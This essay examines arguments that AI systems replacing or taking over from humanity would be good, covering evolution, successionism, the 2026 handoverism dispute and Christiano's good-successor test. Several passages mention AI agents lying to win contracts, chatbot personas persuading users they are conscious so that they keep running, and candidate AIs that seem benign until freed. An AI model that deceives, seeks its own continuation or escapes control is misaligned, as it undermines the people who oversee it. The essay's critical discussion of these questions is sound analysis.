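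Many philosophers doubt that the test proves what Moore wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that he didn't distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was, because "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same stuff. In the same way, goodness could be some natural property even if "good" and the word for that property differ in meaning. William Frankena argued in 1939 that calling it a fallacy to identify goodness with a natural property assumes that the two are different, which is what Moore had to prove.

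So Moore's test can't rule out the possibility that goodness is fitness. But anyone who claims that it is needs evidence. Chemists, for example, supported the claim that water is H₂O by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen and recombining them.

Modern evolutionary theorists usually challenge ethics in another way. Nuccetelli, in *Moral Knowledge*, notes that they now seem able to claim that their challenge doesn't depend on defining an ethical concept in natural terms, or on deriving an "ought" from an "is". One common version is that natural selection gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors have children, and would have done so whether or not the beliefs were true, so we have little reason to trust them. Whether or not this argument works, it doesn't support the claim that victorious AI systems would be better than us, because that claim is itself a moral belief.

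### Is fitness the same thing as goodness?

The evidence is heavily against the idea that outcompeting humans would show AIs are better. Fitness depends on the environment, so if fitness were the same as goodness, Spiegelman's mutant RNA would have been better than ordinary RNA in one tube and no better in the other. A male lion would also be right to kill another male's cubs, and the cuckoo, Hendrycks's example of success through deception, would deserve credit for tricking other birds into raising its young. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a plague that kills every mammal. Nobody would call that good, even though the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals.

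Evolutionary fitness also doesn't guarantee a good life. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, which makes the chicken one of the most successful birds in history. But most chickens bred for meat live about six weeks, in crowded sheds.

Ideas can also spread without being good for anyone. Hendrycks describes Nazism as a meme that passed from Hitler to his associates, then to millions of Germans and to sympathisers abroad. It led people to murder others on a vast scale and also caused the deaths of millions of those it was supposed to benefit. Even if losing the war shows that Nazism wasn't fit, judging ideas by their fitness would have required us to think well of it in 1941, when it was still spreading, and to go on thinking well of it if Germany had won.

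Someone could define "good" as "fit", but then calling AI systems better than us would mean only that they had won, and would give nobody any more reason to welcome the result.

### Does evolution tend towards progress?

Moore saw no fallacy in the view that evolution has in fact made things better. But to know whether it has, we would first have to decide which things are better and then check whether evolution has produced more of them.

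Life began with single cells and now includes whales, crows and people. That looks like progress, but biologists disagree about whether anything pushed evolution in that direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* that chance played such a large part that if the history of life started again, nothing like a human would be likely to appear. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the fossils Gould's book discusses, disagreed because many features have evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates developed similar eyes independently, and both crows and apes make tools. He thought something like human intelligence would probably have evolved eventually.

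Gould later added that complexity can rise even if nothing favours it. Life started out about as simple as it could be, so it had room to become more complex but hardly any to become simpler. If many lineages starting at the bottom each take one step up or down in complexity at random, except that a lineage at the bottom can only step up, the average lineage will be about eight steps from the bottom after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The most complex lineage will also keep reaching new heights, although the lineages remain most crowded near the bottom. Real life looks rather like this, since bacteria are still far more numerous than animals.

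A long-running experiment gives some support to both sides. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and began growing them in identical flasks. Adaptation to the flask was predictable, since all 12 came to grow faster than their ancestor and changed in many of the same ways. But the most striking new ability, feeding on the flask's citrate in the presence of oxygen, depended on luck. Only one population evolved it, and that took more than 30,000 generations.

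Bostrom is more willing than Gould to talk of progress. He thinks the history of life and of humanity shows a trend towards more complexity, knowledge and consciousness. But he rejects what he calls the "Panglossian view", that this record gives us good reason to expect further improvement. His first objection is that we would see such a record even if it were a fluke. Suppose life dies out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins. Every observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a history of apparent success. So we can't tell from our own history, without closer study, whether intelligent life was nearly inevitable or extremely improbable.

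His other objection is that even a reliable trend can end. Moore had made a similar point about Spencer, who treated the rise of humanity as a law of nature. Natural selection is a law, in that certain results follow from certain conditions, but the rise of humanity was an event that depended on the conditions at the time. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to our extinction.

Besides, the trend that biologists argue about is mostly one of complexity, which isn't the same as value. A tax code can be more complicated than a sonnet without being better. Even a proof that evolution always increases complexity would not answer Moore's question about which things are better.

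### Does competition reward good qualities?

The most plausible defence of the winners is that fitness and goodness, though different, tend to go together. To displace humanity, AI systems would need a very accurate understanding of physics, economics and people, because mistakes would do them serious harm. They would also have to work together in enormous numbers, which would be difficult if they constantly cheated one another. We admire knowledge and cooperation, so beings that won through them would probably have considerable merit.

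History provides some support for this. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists because they were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and several of them helped its enemies build the atomic bomb. South Korea, which is now free and open to trade, is far richer than North Korea. Countries that tolerate criticism can discover their mistakes, and those that pay their debts can borrow more cheaply in wartime. Spencer may have been too optimistic in believing that war would give way to industry, but his belief came from this kind of observation.

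So winning may be evidence of good qualities. How much evidence depends on how far those qualities help. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that our rivals are worth having and that they aren't, and then learn that they have won. These are the results for some invented chances of winning:

| Chance of winning if they are worth having | Chance of winning if they aren't | Chance that the winners are worth having |
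|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

If good qualities are a handicap in competition, winning is evidence against the winners being better. We can't tell which case applies to AI just from knowing that there was a competition.

Traits that help an AI compete don't necessarily make it better. Competition rewards accuracy only where errors hurt whoever makes them, and the silent calculators' errors didn't hurt them. A system that knows the truth can also lie about it, as agents did to win contracts in the Bidding Arena. Cooperation needn't extend to anyone who can't return the favour, and intelligence helps with almost any aim, including terrible ones.

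Competition between countries has favoured decent treatment of people partly because rulers needed workers and soldiers. Machines could end that need, so the historical pattern may not continue. Competition might still reward whoever treated the machines well, but only if good treatment made the machines more productive.

### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Bostrom's paper describes what could happen if competition stopped rewarding the things that make life worthwhile. His first scenario begins with "uploads", human minds scanned from brains and run as software. Uploads can copy themselves and hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. One upload decides that it doesn't need to know arithmetic because it can hire an arithmetic program. Another hires a program to put its thoughts into words, and then one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking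 enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

The result might be an extremely intelligent and wealthy economy with no conscious beings in it, which Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society". He compares its members to companies. We don't usually believe that a company has feelings apart from those of the people who work there, and we close one down without pity if it benefits nobody. Bostrom objects to this scenario because the machines aren't conscious, so nothing can go well or badly for any of them. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

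In his second scenario the winners are conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, music, sex, sport and friendship for their own sake. These pleasures exist because the tendencies behind them helped our ancestors, or at least didn't hurt them too much. In the future the fittest beings might be those that spend every moment on dull, repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

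A small cost can be enough to bring this about. Suppose that two kinds of mind start with 1,000 members each. The workers never play, and their numbers grow by 10 per cent in each generation. The players spend part of their income on fun, and grow by only 5 per cent:

| Generation | Players | Workers | Players' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 50 | About 11,500 | About 117,000 | 9% |
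| 100 | About 132,000 | About 13.8 million | 0.9% |

The players have done well by their own standards, since there are 132 times as many of them as before. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from this kind of defeat, in which a group keeps growing but its share of the population and wealth shrinks. He thinks even the milder kind would be a disaster, because the workers would use up land, sunlight and matter that others could have used for something worthwhile. He also doubts that the players could keep their property forever.

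Bostrom points out that people have free time now because economies have grown faster than populations. Most of us want far fewer children than we could support, and a child takes over a decade to grow up. Uploads or AI systems could copy themselves at once, so their population might double in days. Economic growth couldn't keep up, and average income would fall until nobody could afford to make more copies, leaving nothing to spare for play.

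Play might still survive as a form of display. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of its tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health to peahens. Human art and humour may have similar origins. But Bostrom gives several reasons not to rely on display to preserve play. Many displays help animals to attract mates, and software doesn't need mates. An auditor who could inspect a program directly would learn more than any display could reveal. Some displays are also not worth having, and he mentions ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of north-western America, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

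It is much harder to say whether selection could remove consciousness, because nobody knows what resources consciousness requires or what it does. Selection for certain kinds of intelligence will preserve consciousness if it comes automatically with them, but selection may remove it if it is an optional extra that uses energy. Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to rule out either scenario, which is enough to undermine the idea that the winners are bound to be better.

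Bostrom's remedy is to change what counts as fit. Governments could, for example, tax the outsourcing of thought and use the money to support minds that enjoy their lives. He says it would be misleading to call this "helping the weak and unfit", because laws and institutions partly determine who is fit. That is also a good answer to anyone who thinks it would be unnatural to interfere with the competition between humans and AI, since competition in human society has always had rules of some kind.

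But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a single power or stable alliance with no rivals anywhere, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could preserve music and humor, but he admits that it might also become a permanent worldwide tyranny.

### Would the winners benefit?

Hendrycks argues that unrestrained evolution would be bad for AI systems as well as for us. Evolution doesn't work for the good of a species. It gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that makes many of us ill now that food is plentiful, and a preference for our own kin that he thinks encourages racism. Above all, it produces arms races. Predators evolve sharper claws and their prey evolve harder shells, and after millions of years of injury and effort, neither may be better off than its ancestors.

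AI systems could get into the same position. Suppose two rival families of systems each use a fifth of their computers to attack the other and defend themselves. If they are evenly matched, neither gains anything, and both would be better off if they agreed to stop. But if only one stopped, the other could take everything it had. Hendrycks fears a world of AI systems "locked in perpetual conflict".

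This argument matters only if something can be good or bad for an AI system. If the winners had no feelings or interests, they could neither suffer from an arms race nor enjoy their victory. The argument also assumes that rivals remain. One system that defeated all the others, or a group that made a binding agreement, could end the race and spend its resources on something better. Arms races can also produce something of value, such as the speed of the cheetah and the gazelle. Even so, Hendrycks gives people who care about AI systems for their own sake a good reason not to let natural selection design them.

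### Humanity's own victories

Humans have displaced many other species and have often taken this as proof of their own importance. In 1741 a shipwrecked expedition found Steller's sea cow, a huge and harmless relative of the manatee, off an island in the Bering Sea. Hunters had killed the last known one by 1768. Perhaps a human life is worth more than a sea cow's. If so, the reason must be what people can think, feel and do, and that reason applied equally before the hunting began.

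Peoples have used the same argument against one another. Moore wrote that, once Darwin's theory became popular, it was supposed that the "higher races" had shown a tendency to survive lower ones, such as the Native Americans. He then wrote, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." However he meant it, that sentence fairly describes what a conquest proves. The conquest of the Americas may prove even less, because smallpox and other European diseases did much of the killing, and inheriting some resistance to smallpox doesn't make a people morally better.

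The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had followed a law against killing for centuries. In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived with guns, clubs and axes. The Moriori met and decided to keep their law and offer peace. The invaders killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori were left. In those same decades British settlers were taking Māori land in New Zealand. If displacing people made the victors better, the invaders of the Chathams were better than the Moriori, and the British were better than both, even though all that increased from one group to the next was military power.

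Anyone who rejects this reasoning when one people conquers another should also reject it when AI displaces humans. The AI systems could still be better than us, just as a conqueror can happen to be kinder or wiser than the people it conquers. Bostrom's empty society is one possible outcome, and a world of happy, curious and generous machines is another. We couldn't tell which we were facing from the machines' victory, so we would have to examine the machines themselves.

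None of this shows that humans deserve to stay in charge, either. We are in charge largely because our ancestors were good at taking land and food from others, and that justifies our position no better than it would justify an AI's. People who defend human rule by pointing out that we won would have no grounds to object if a machine later did the same. A better defence could appeal to, for example, what people would lose by being displaced, or their right to decide their own future.

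## On what grounds do some people welcome AI successors?

People who welcome AI successors say that nobody can stop the machines, that the machines continue a trend as old as the universe, that the machines are our children, or that they will know better than we do what is right. Few say that the winner of a competition must be better, but two of these reasons depend more on winning than they seem to.

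### The supporters

Moravec was cheerful about machines replacing us. In a passage reproduced in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he described them as our progeny, "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also compares AI to children. "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled," he said, and he expects AI to grow up as children do. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

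The views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, are known mostly from other people's accounts. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life is the desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that things will almost certainly go well if we leave digital minds free. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has called humanity a small stepping stone on the universe's path towards greater complexity. He expects advanced AIs to be most interested in one another and to move into space, where most of the resources are.

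The effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants technology to advance faster, appeal to physics. Their co-founder Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, claims that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". Free energy is energy that can do work, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. The movement aims to help this process along and has no particular loyalty to biological life.

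Musk did not always welcome AI successors. In August 2014 he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system. But on 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

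People disagree about what Musk meant. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who took him to be describing a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says the remark recasts his old warning, and adds that he is still concerned about AI safety. Musk didn't say in the remark that humans should or will die out, but he did describe an outcome he had once hoped to avoid as a success.

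Others don't want humanity to go extinct but accept the risk. Michael Druggan, whose posts appear in *AI 161 Part 2*, wrote that humanity can "pass the torch" to a more intelligent species. He also wrote that in his ideal future humans would live peacefully alongside superintelligence, and he thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk.

The journalist Sigal Samuel identifies a further reason in the definition that Torres quotes. Successionists, she writes, believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. The reasons differ in how much they depend on winning:

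| Reason | Who gives it | Does it depend on winning? |
|---|---|---|
| Succession is inevitable | Sutton | Yes. It predicts that the most intelligent systems will win, and asks us to accept the result |
| It continues a cosmic trend | Page, Schmidhuber, the effective accelerationists | Mostly. The trend is a record of what has spread so far |
| The machines are our offspring | Moravec, Sutton | No. Children don't have to defeat their parents |
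| Greater intelligence brings moral insight | The successionists Samuel describes | No. A machine could be wise without ever taking over |

### "It is inevitable"

Sutton set out his case for inevitability in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
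3. They won't stop when machines reach the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI, or to people enhanced by AI. Hendrycks and Moravec make the same prediction, and his is open to the same doubts.

The first step is true, but the lack of a world government doesn't by itself prevent countries from agreeing to stop doing something profitable. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a much harder case, because those chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes and nobody expected them to help win a war.

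Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, agrees with Sutton that machines will surpass us at nearly everything, because people always want better machines. He doubts they will replace us, since people want to go on existing and nobody would invest in a project to replace them. This is a good reason to doubt that many people will deliberately choose replacement, but a weaker reason to doubt gradual disempowerment, in which investors pay only for cheaper accountants, better weapons and faster research.

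Many people in the AI industry apparently expect to lose control, which Ball calls the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. This belief can help make itself true, because if every laboratory assumes that its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, each has a reason to go ahead and can then point to the others as proof that nobody could have stopped it.

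Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company to automate work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that our only real choice about the automation of labour is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. Their argument is not about human extinction. But even a choice about timing alone matters a great deal. If displacement came a century later, several billion more people would live their whole lives in a world run by humans, and humanity would have a hundred more years to influence what kind of machines came next.

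Even if displacement were certain, that would not be a reason to welcome it, though it might be a reason not to waste effort resisting it. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but nobody thinks a lifeless Earth would therefore be an improvement.

### "It continues a cosmic trend"

Biologists dispute whether evolution has a direction at all, and a direction wouldn't make its latest product good. Verdon's version looks firmer because it cites a result in physics, by Jeremy England. England (2013), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, considered a process that turns one arrangement of matter, A, into another, B, and derived this inequality:

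heat released + increase in internal entropy ≥ ln(chance of A becoming B ÷ chance of B becoming A)

Both terms on the left are in natural units, in which heat is divided by temperature and Boltzmann's constant. If A is a million times more likely to turn into B than B is to turn back into A, the two terms must add up to at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. A bacterium that divides is extremely unlikely to reverse the division, so its growth must release a minimum amount of heat.

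The inequality sets a minimum on how much entropy a process must produce if it is hard to reverse. It doesn't imply that the process that produces the most entropy is the most likely. England also suggested that matter with a steady source of energy may, in some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it. Verdon turns this hypothesis about some physical systems into a tendency of the whole universe.

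Even if Verdon were right about the physics, turning energy into entropy would be a strange thing to value. A forest fire releases in a few days energy that the trees took decades to store, so by this standard starting one would be a good act. One commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* advises extreme scepticism towards any formula that assigns the most value to a uniform cloud of gas. The advice applies here because, as far as physicists can tell, the growth of entropy eventually leads to something like a thin, uniform gas. It is also unclear why these futures would need a movement to promote them if the universe favoured them as strongly as Verdon says.

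Schmidhuber's complexity is a more attractive goal than entropy, but its supporters still have to explain whom a more complex universe would be better for. Samuel argues that no cosmic authority assigns value, that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but it doesn't show that humans matter more than machines, because a machine with a life of its own could be valuable to itself in the same way.

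### "They are our children"

The comparison with children is persuasive because parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope they will do better, and few parents regard this as a defeat. The comparison also fits today's language models well, since their output resembles the human writing they learned from.

How much a successor inherits from us depends on how people build it. Sutton thinks that imitating human text is a poor route to intelligence, and wants systems that learn from their own experience. Such a system might be much more capable than a language model and take after us much less. His comparison therefore probably applies least to the kind of AI he prefers.

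Children in ordinary families also don't take over by force. Their parents grow old and die of other causes, and until then they usually keep their house and their vote. Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment appeared earlier, points out that most people want their actual children to inherit the future, and that successionism would deny them this. Parents wouldn't have to approve of an adopted son turning his brothers and sisters out of the house just because he was family too.

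Parents also have duties before a child grows up, and Sutton accepts that people guide and teach their children. The makers of an AI system have much more influence over its character than any parent has over a child's. If they could have made it kind but carelessly made it ruthless, calling it their child would make their conduct worse.

Sutton said in the 2025 interview that it is partly up to us whether we see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He is right that their origin doesn't force either attitude on us. It would make sense to see what they are like before choosing.

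### "They will be wiser than us"

If greater intelligence brought greater moral insight, people would have a reason to trust superintelligent machines apart from the machines' success in competition. The standard reply is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012) that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal.

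A chess program, for example, looks ahead, gives each position a score, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Putting a minus sign in front of every score reverses the program's goal without changing its skill, because the same search will now find good ways to lose.

Bostrom says "nearly" because a very simple system can't pursue a goal it can't represent, and a system whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Language models learn their abilities and values together in training, rather than having a goal written in a separate line of code, so the two could easily be correlated in practice.

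Some philosophers think the thesis is false, or at least misleading, because they are moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Their argument needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
3. A being that fully understood that an act was wrong would be moved not to do it.

Philosophers have argued about the first premise for centuries without settling it. AI's recent success in mathematics may lend some support to the second, if moral truths resemble mathematical ones. But nobody knows how to check a moral theory the way a computer can check a proof.

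The third premise matters most here. Plenty of people seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and some psychopaths can say quite accurately what morality requires. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. A realist can answer that such people don't *fully* understand what they are doing. That may be so, but then full understanding includes caring about what is right, which skill at planning and prediction doesn't guarantee. Bostrom's thesis can therefore hold even if moral realism is true.

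In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom Framework for AI Motivations* (2019), the statistician Olle Häggström, a critic of successionism, considered four objections to the framework, including moral realism. He found them far from conclusive, but serious enough to call for humility about the framework's predictions. This seems a fair verdict, and it does little to help successionists. Their case depends on machines reliably becoming good as they become intelligent, so their critics need only show a substantial chance that this won't happen.

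Even if moral realists are right, that might not favour replacing humanity. A morally superior machine could conclude that it would be wrong to take the world from the people who live in it, and offer them advice instead. We would also need some way to recognise that it was morally superior. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He mentions that some users of ChatGPT 4o became emotionally dependent on it and argued for AI rights, although few people would want that model to run the future.

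### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit mainly examines why successionism appeals to people, whether or not it is true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who build AI generally think of themselves as good, yet many know the arguments that their work could end in disaster. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology makes life better.

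A belief that reduces this discomfort has an advantage over rival beliefs. Successionism reduces much of it by letting people see the builder as a hero, the loss as progress and the likely future as good. Attitudes that people already hold, such as guilt about how humans treat animals, can also make it more appealing. Kulveit adds that AI systems may now spread it too. Users are more likely to help a chatbot persona keep running if it convinces them that it is conscious, so selection may favour personas with something like successionist beliefs.

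The obvious objection is that one can explain any belief this way. A reader who commented on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* noted that people might believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy having secret and important knowledge. Kulveit replied that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, so its usefulness can't explain its spread. He also thinks that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes, and that ethics is so hard that people can find impressive arguments for whatever they already believe.

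His reply makes the explanation more plausible, but he has no data on who holds the belief or how they came to it. Even if successionism spreads because it is a very fit meme, it could still be true.

### Replacement and handover

Torres objects that the term "AI successionism" hides the fact that many people want humans themselves to become posthuman, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who favour merging with machines.

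Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace us from those who want posthumans and ordinary humans to coexist, but doubts that coexistence could last, because posthumans would have no use for us and we would be using resources they could put to other purposes. That prediction may be right, but it is unfair to call people "pro-extinction" for wanting a future in which they sincerely expect ordinary humans to survive.

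Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a different idea, "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

A handover on those terms would count as displacement if people couldn't reverse it, even if they lived comfortably afterwards. The case for it depends on whether AI would make better decisions, whether people could know this in advance, and whether better decisions would be enough to justify it. Competition plays no part in that case. Teslo doubts that anyone could verify the machine's benevolence, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

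### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo published her essay on 11 November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She reported that few people there welcomed extinction, but many regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her it wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. She estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supported handover, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). This is one writer's estimate and would be risky to rely on.

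Two weeks later the argument reached the heads of the companies. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. These employees reasoned that refusing would be irrational if AI could demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

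Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which his view was mixed. He wrote that society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...".

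Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Mills (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating such slogans without doing anything different in their products. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

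All three executives publicly opposed handing society to AI, but commentators disagree about whether Amodei means it. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer that he supports handover from his writings and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he has said in public.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks works well for cars, since a country that disliked its self-driving cars could go back to human drivers. It works less well for AI research, where designing the next model is a task that also influences who will make decisions later. Amodei accepts that automating AI research may need limits. This automation was already well under way, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports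 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had written over 90 per cent of its codebase by September.

Mowshowitz argues that the companies reject handover without having a better plan. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. The proposal would work only if something capped the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a cap.

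## If the successors were better, should humans give way?

AI systems might be better than us for reasons unrelated to competition, such as being happier, kinder, or less likely to start wars. That would not settle whether humans should make room for them. A kinder and happier family might get more out of your house than you do, but few people would say you ought to move out.

### What would make a successor good?

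Most answers begin with consciousness, since a world without it would be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society. The Trajectory's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. But consciousness can't be enough, because a conscious being may be miserable, and a trillion AI systems in constant pain would be worse than none.

A successor's values matter too. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished an AI that deserves our compassion from one whose wishes it would be good to fulfil. A commentary on the essay, *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, draws a comparison with animals. Many people think animals such as chimpanzees deserve moral consideration because they can suffer, but hardly anyone concludes that they should govern a country.

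Some people also want successors to carry on what humans care about. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. For example, someone writing a history of Portugal has more reason to finish it if somebody will want to read it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander is more willing to accept AI successors if they are clearly separate individuals, and he also asks whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, though it might have no reason to write songs.

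These requirements all concern what the successors are like, not how they came to power. A wise and happy AI system could still have taken power unjustly.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has built a podcast and a series of symposiums around the idea of a "worthy successor". In a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes this successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Sigal Samuel's article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes Faggella's New York symposium of September 2025, where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where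 most people disagreed with him.

An AI could meet both of Faggella's criteria, by being conscious and continuing to develop new powers, and still use those powers cruelly. His definition is also unclear about who has to prefer the successor. If Faggella would gladly hand over the future and Carson wouldn't, the definition doesn't settle what they should do.

### Christiano's gamble

Christiano offered a more exact standard. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If the future under an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90 on average, so a good successor's future has to be worth more than 90. He guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover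 about 25 per cent of what we lose by failing to align it. He was very unsure of this, and thought further reflection might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

He was mainly asking what AI systems would do with the other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth. An AI could therefore do well by this standard while treating the people already here badly.

Christiano distrusted the comparison between AI and children. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare AI with companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading across the universe in pursuit of profit. Matthew Barnett replies in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people who expect little good from unaligned AI are often picturing a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share our social and moral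 concepts. He finds it largely arbitrary to favour human values over theirs, and would give them legal standing and some control of the future, as he would human children. Today's language models do share many of our concepts, but an AI could share our concepts and still harm us.

Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and gave an argument for this that he admitted was crazy and hopelessly impractical. Suppose we simulate the evolution of intelligent life, and hand our world to the simulated civilisation shortly before it reaches our own stage of development. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and get another from whoever was simulating it, and none would have to accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction from building AI.

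Selfish civilisations would spoil the arrangement by taking a new planet and keeping the old one. Each civilisation should therefore test its candidates and free only those that would do the same for others. If one candidate in ten passed, finding a suitable one would take about ten times the resources. Christiano added that we can't be sure we aren't inside such a test ourselves, so we have a selfish reason to be generous.

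Even so, he preferred to build aligned AI. Handing over the world may be irreversible, whereas people who keep control can study the question for another century and then hand it over if they still want to. He regarded a good unaligned successor as a "plausible Plan B" in case alignment proved too difficult.

### How could anyone check?

Christiano's test fails if a candidate can seem nice until someone frees it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI in ten would be a good successor, and that a test passes 95 per cent of the good ones. If it also passes 20 per cent of the bad ones, only about 35 per cent of the AIs that pass will be good. To raise that share above 90 per cent, the testers would have to catch about 99 of every 100 bad candidates, some of which may know far more about testing than they do.

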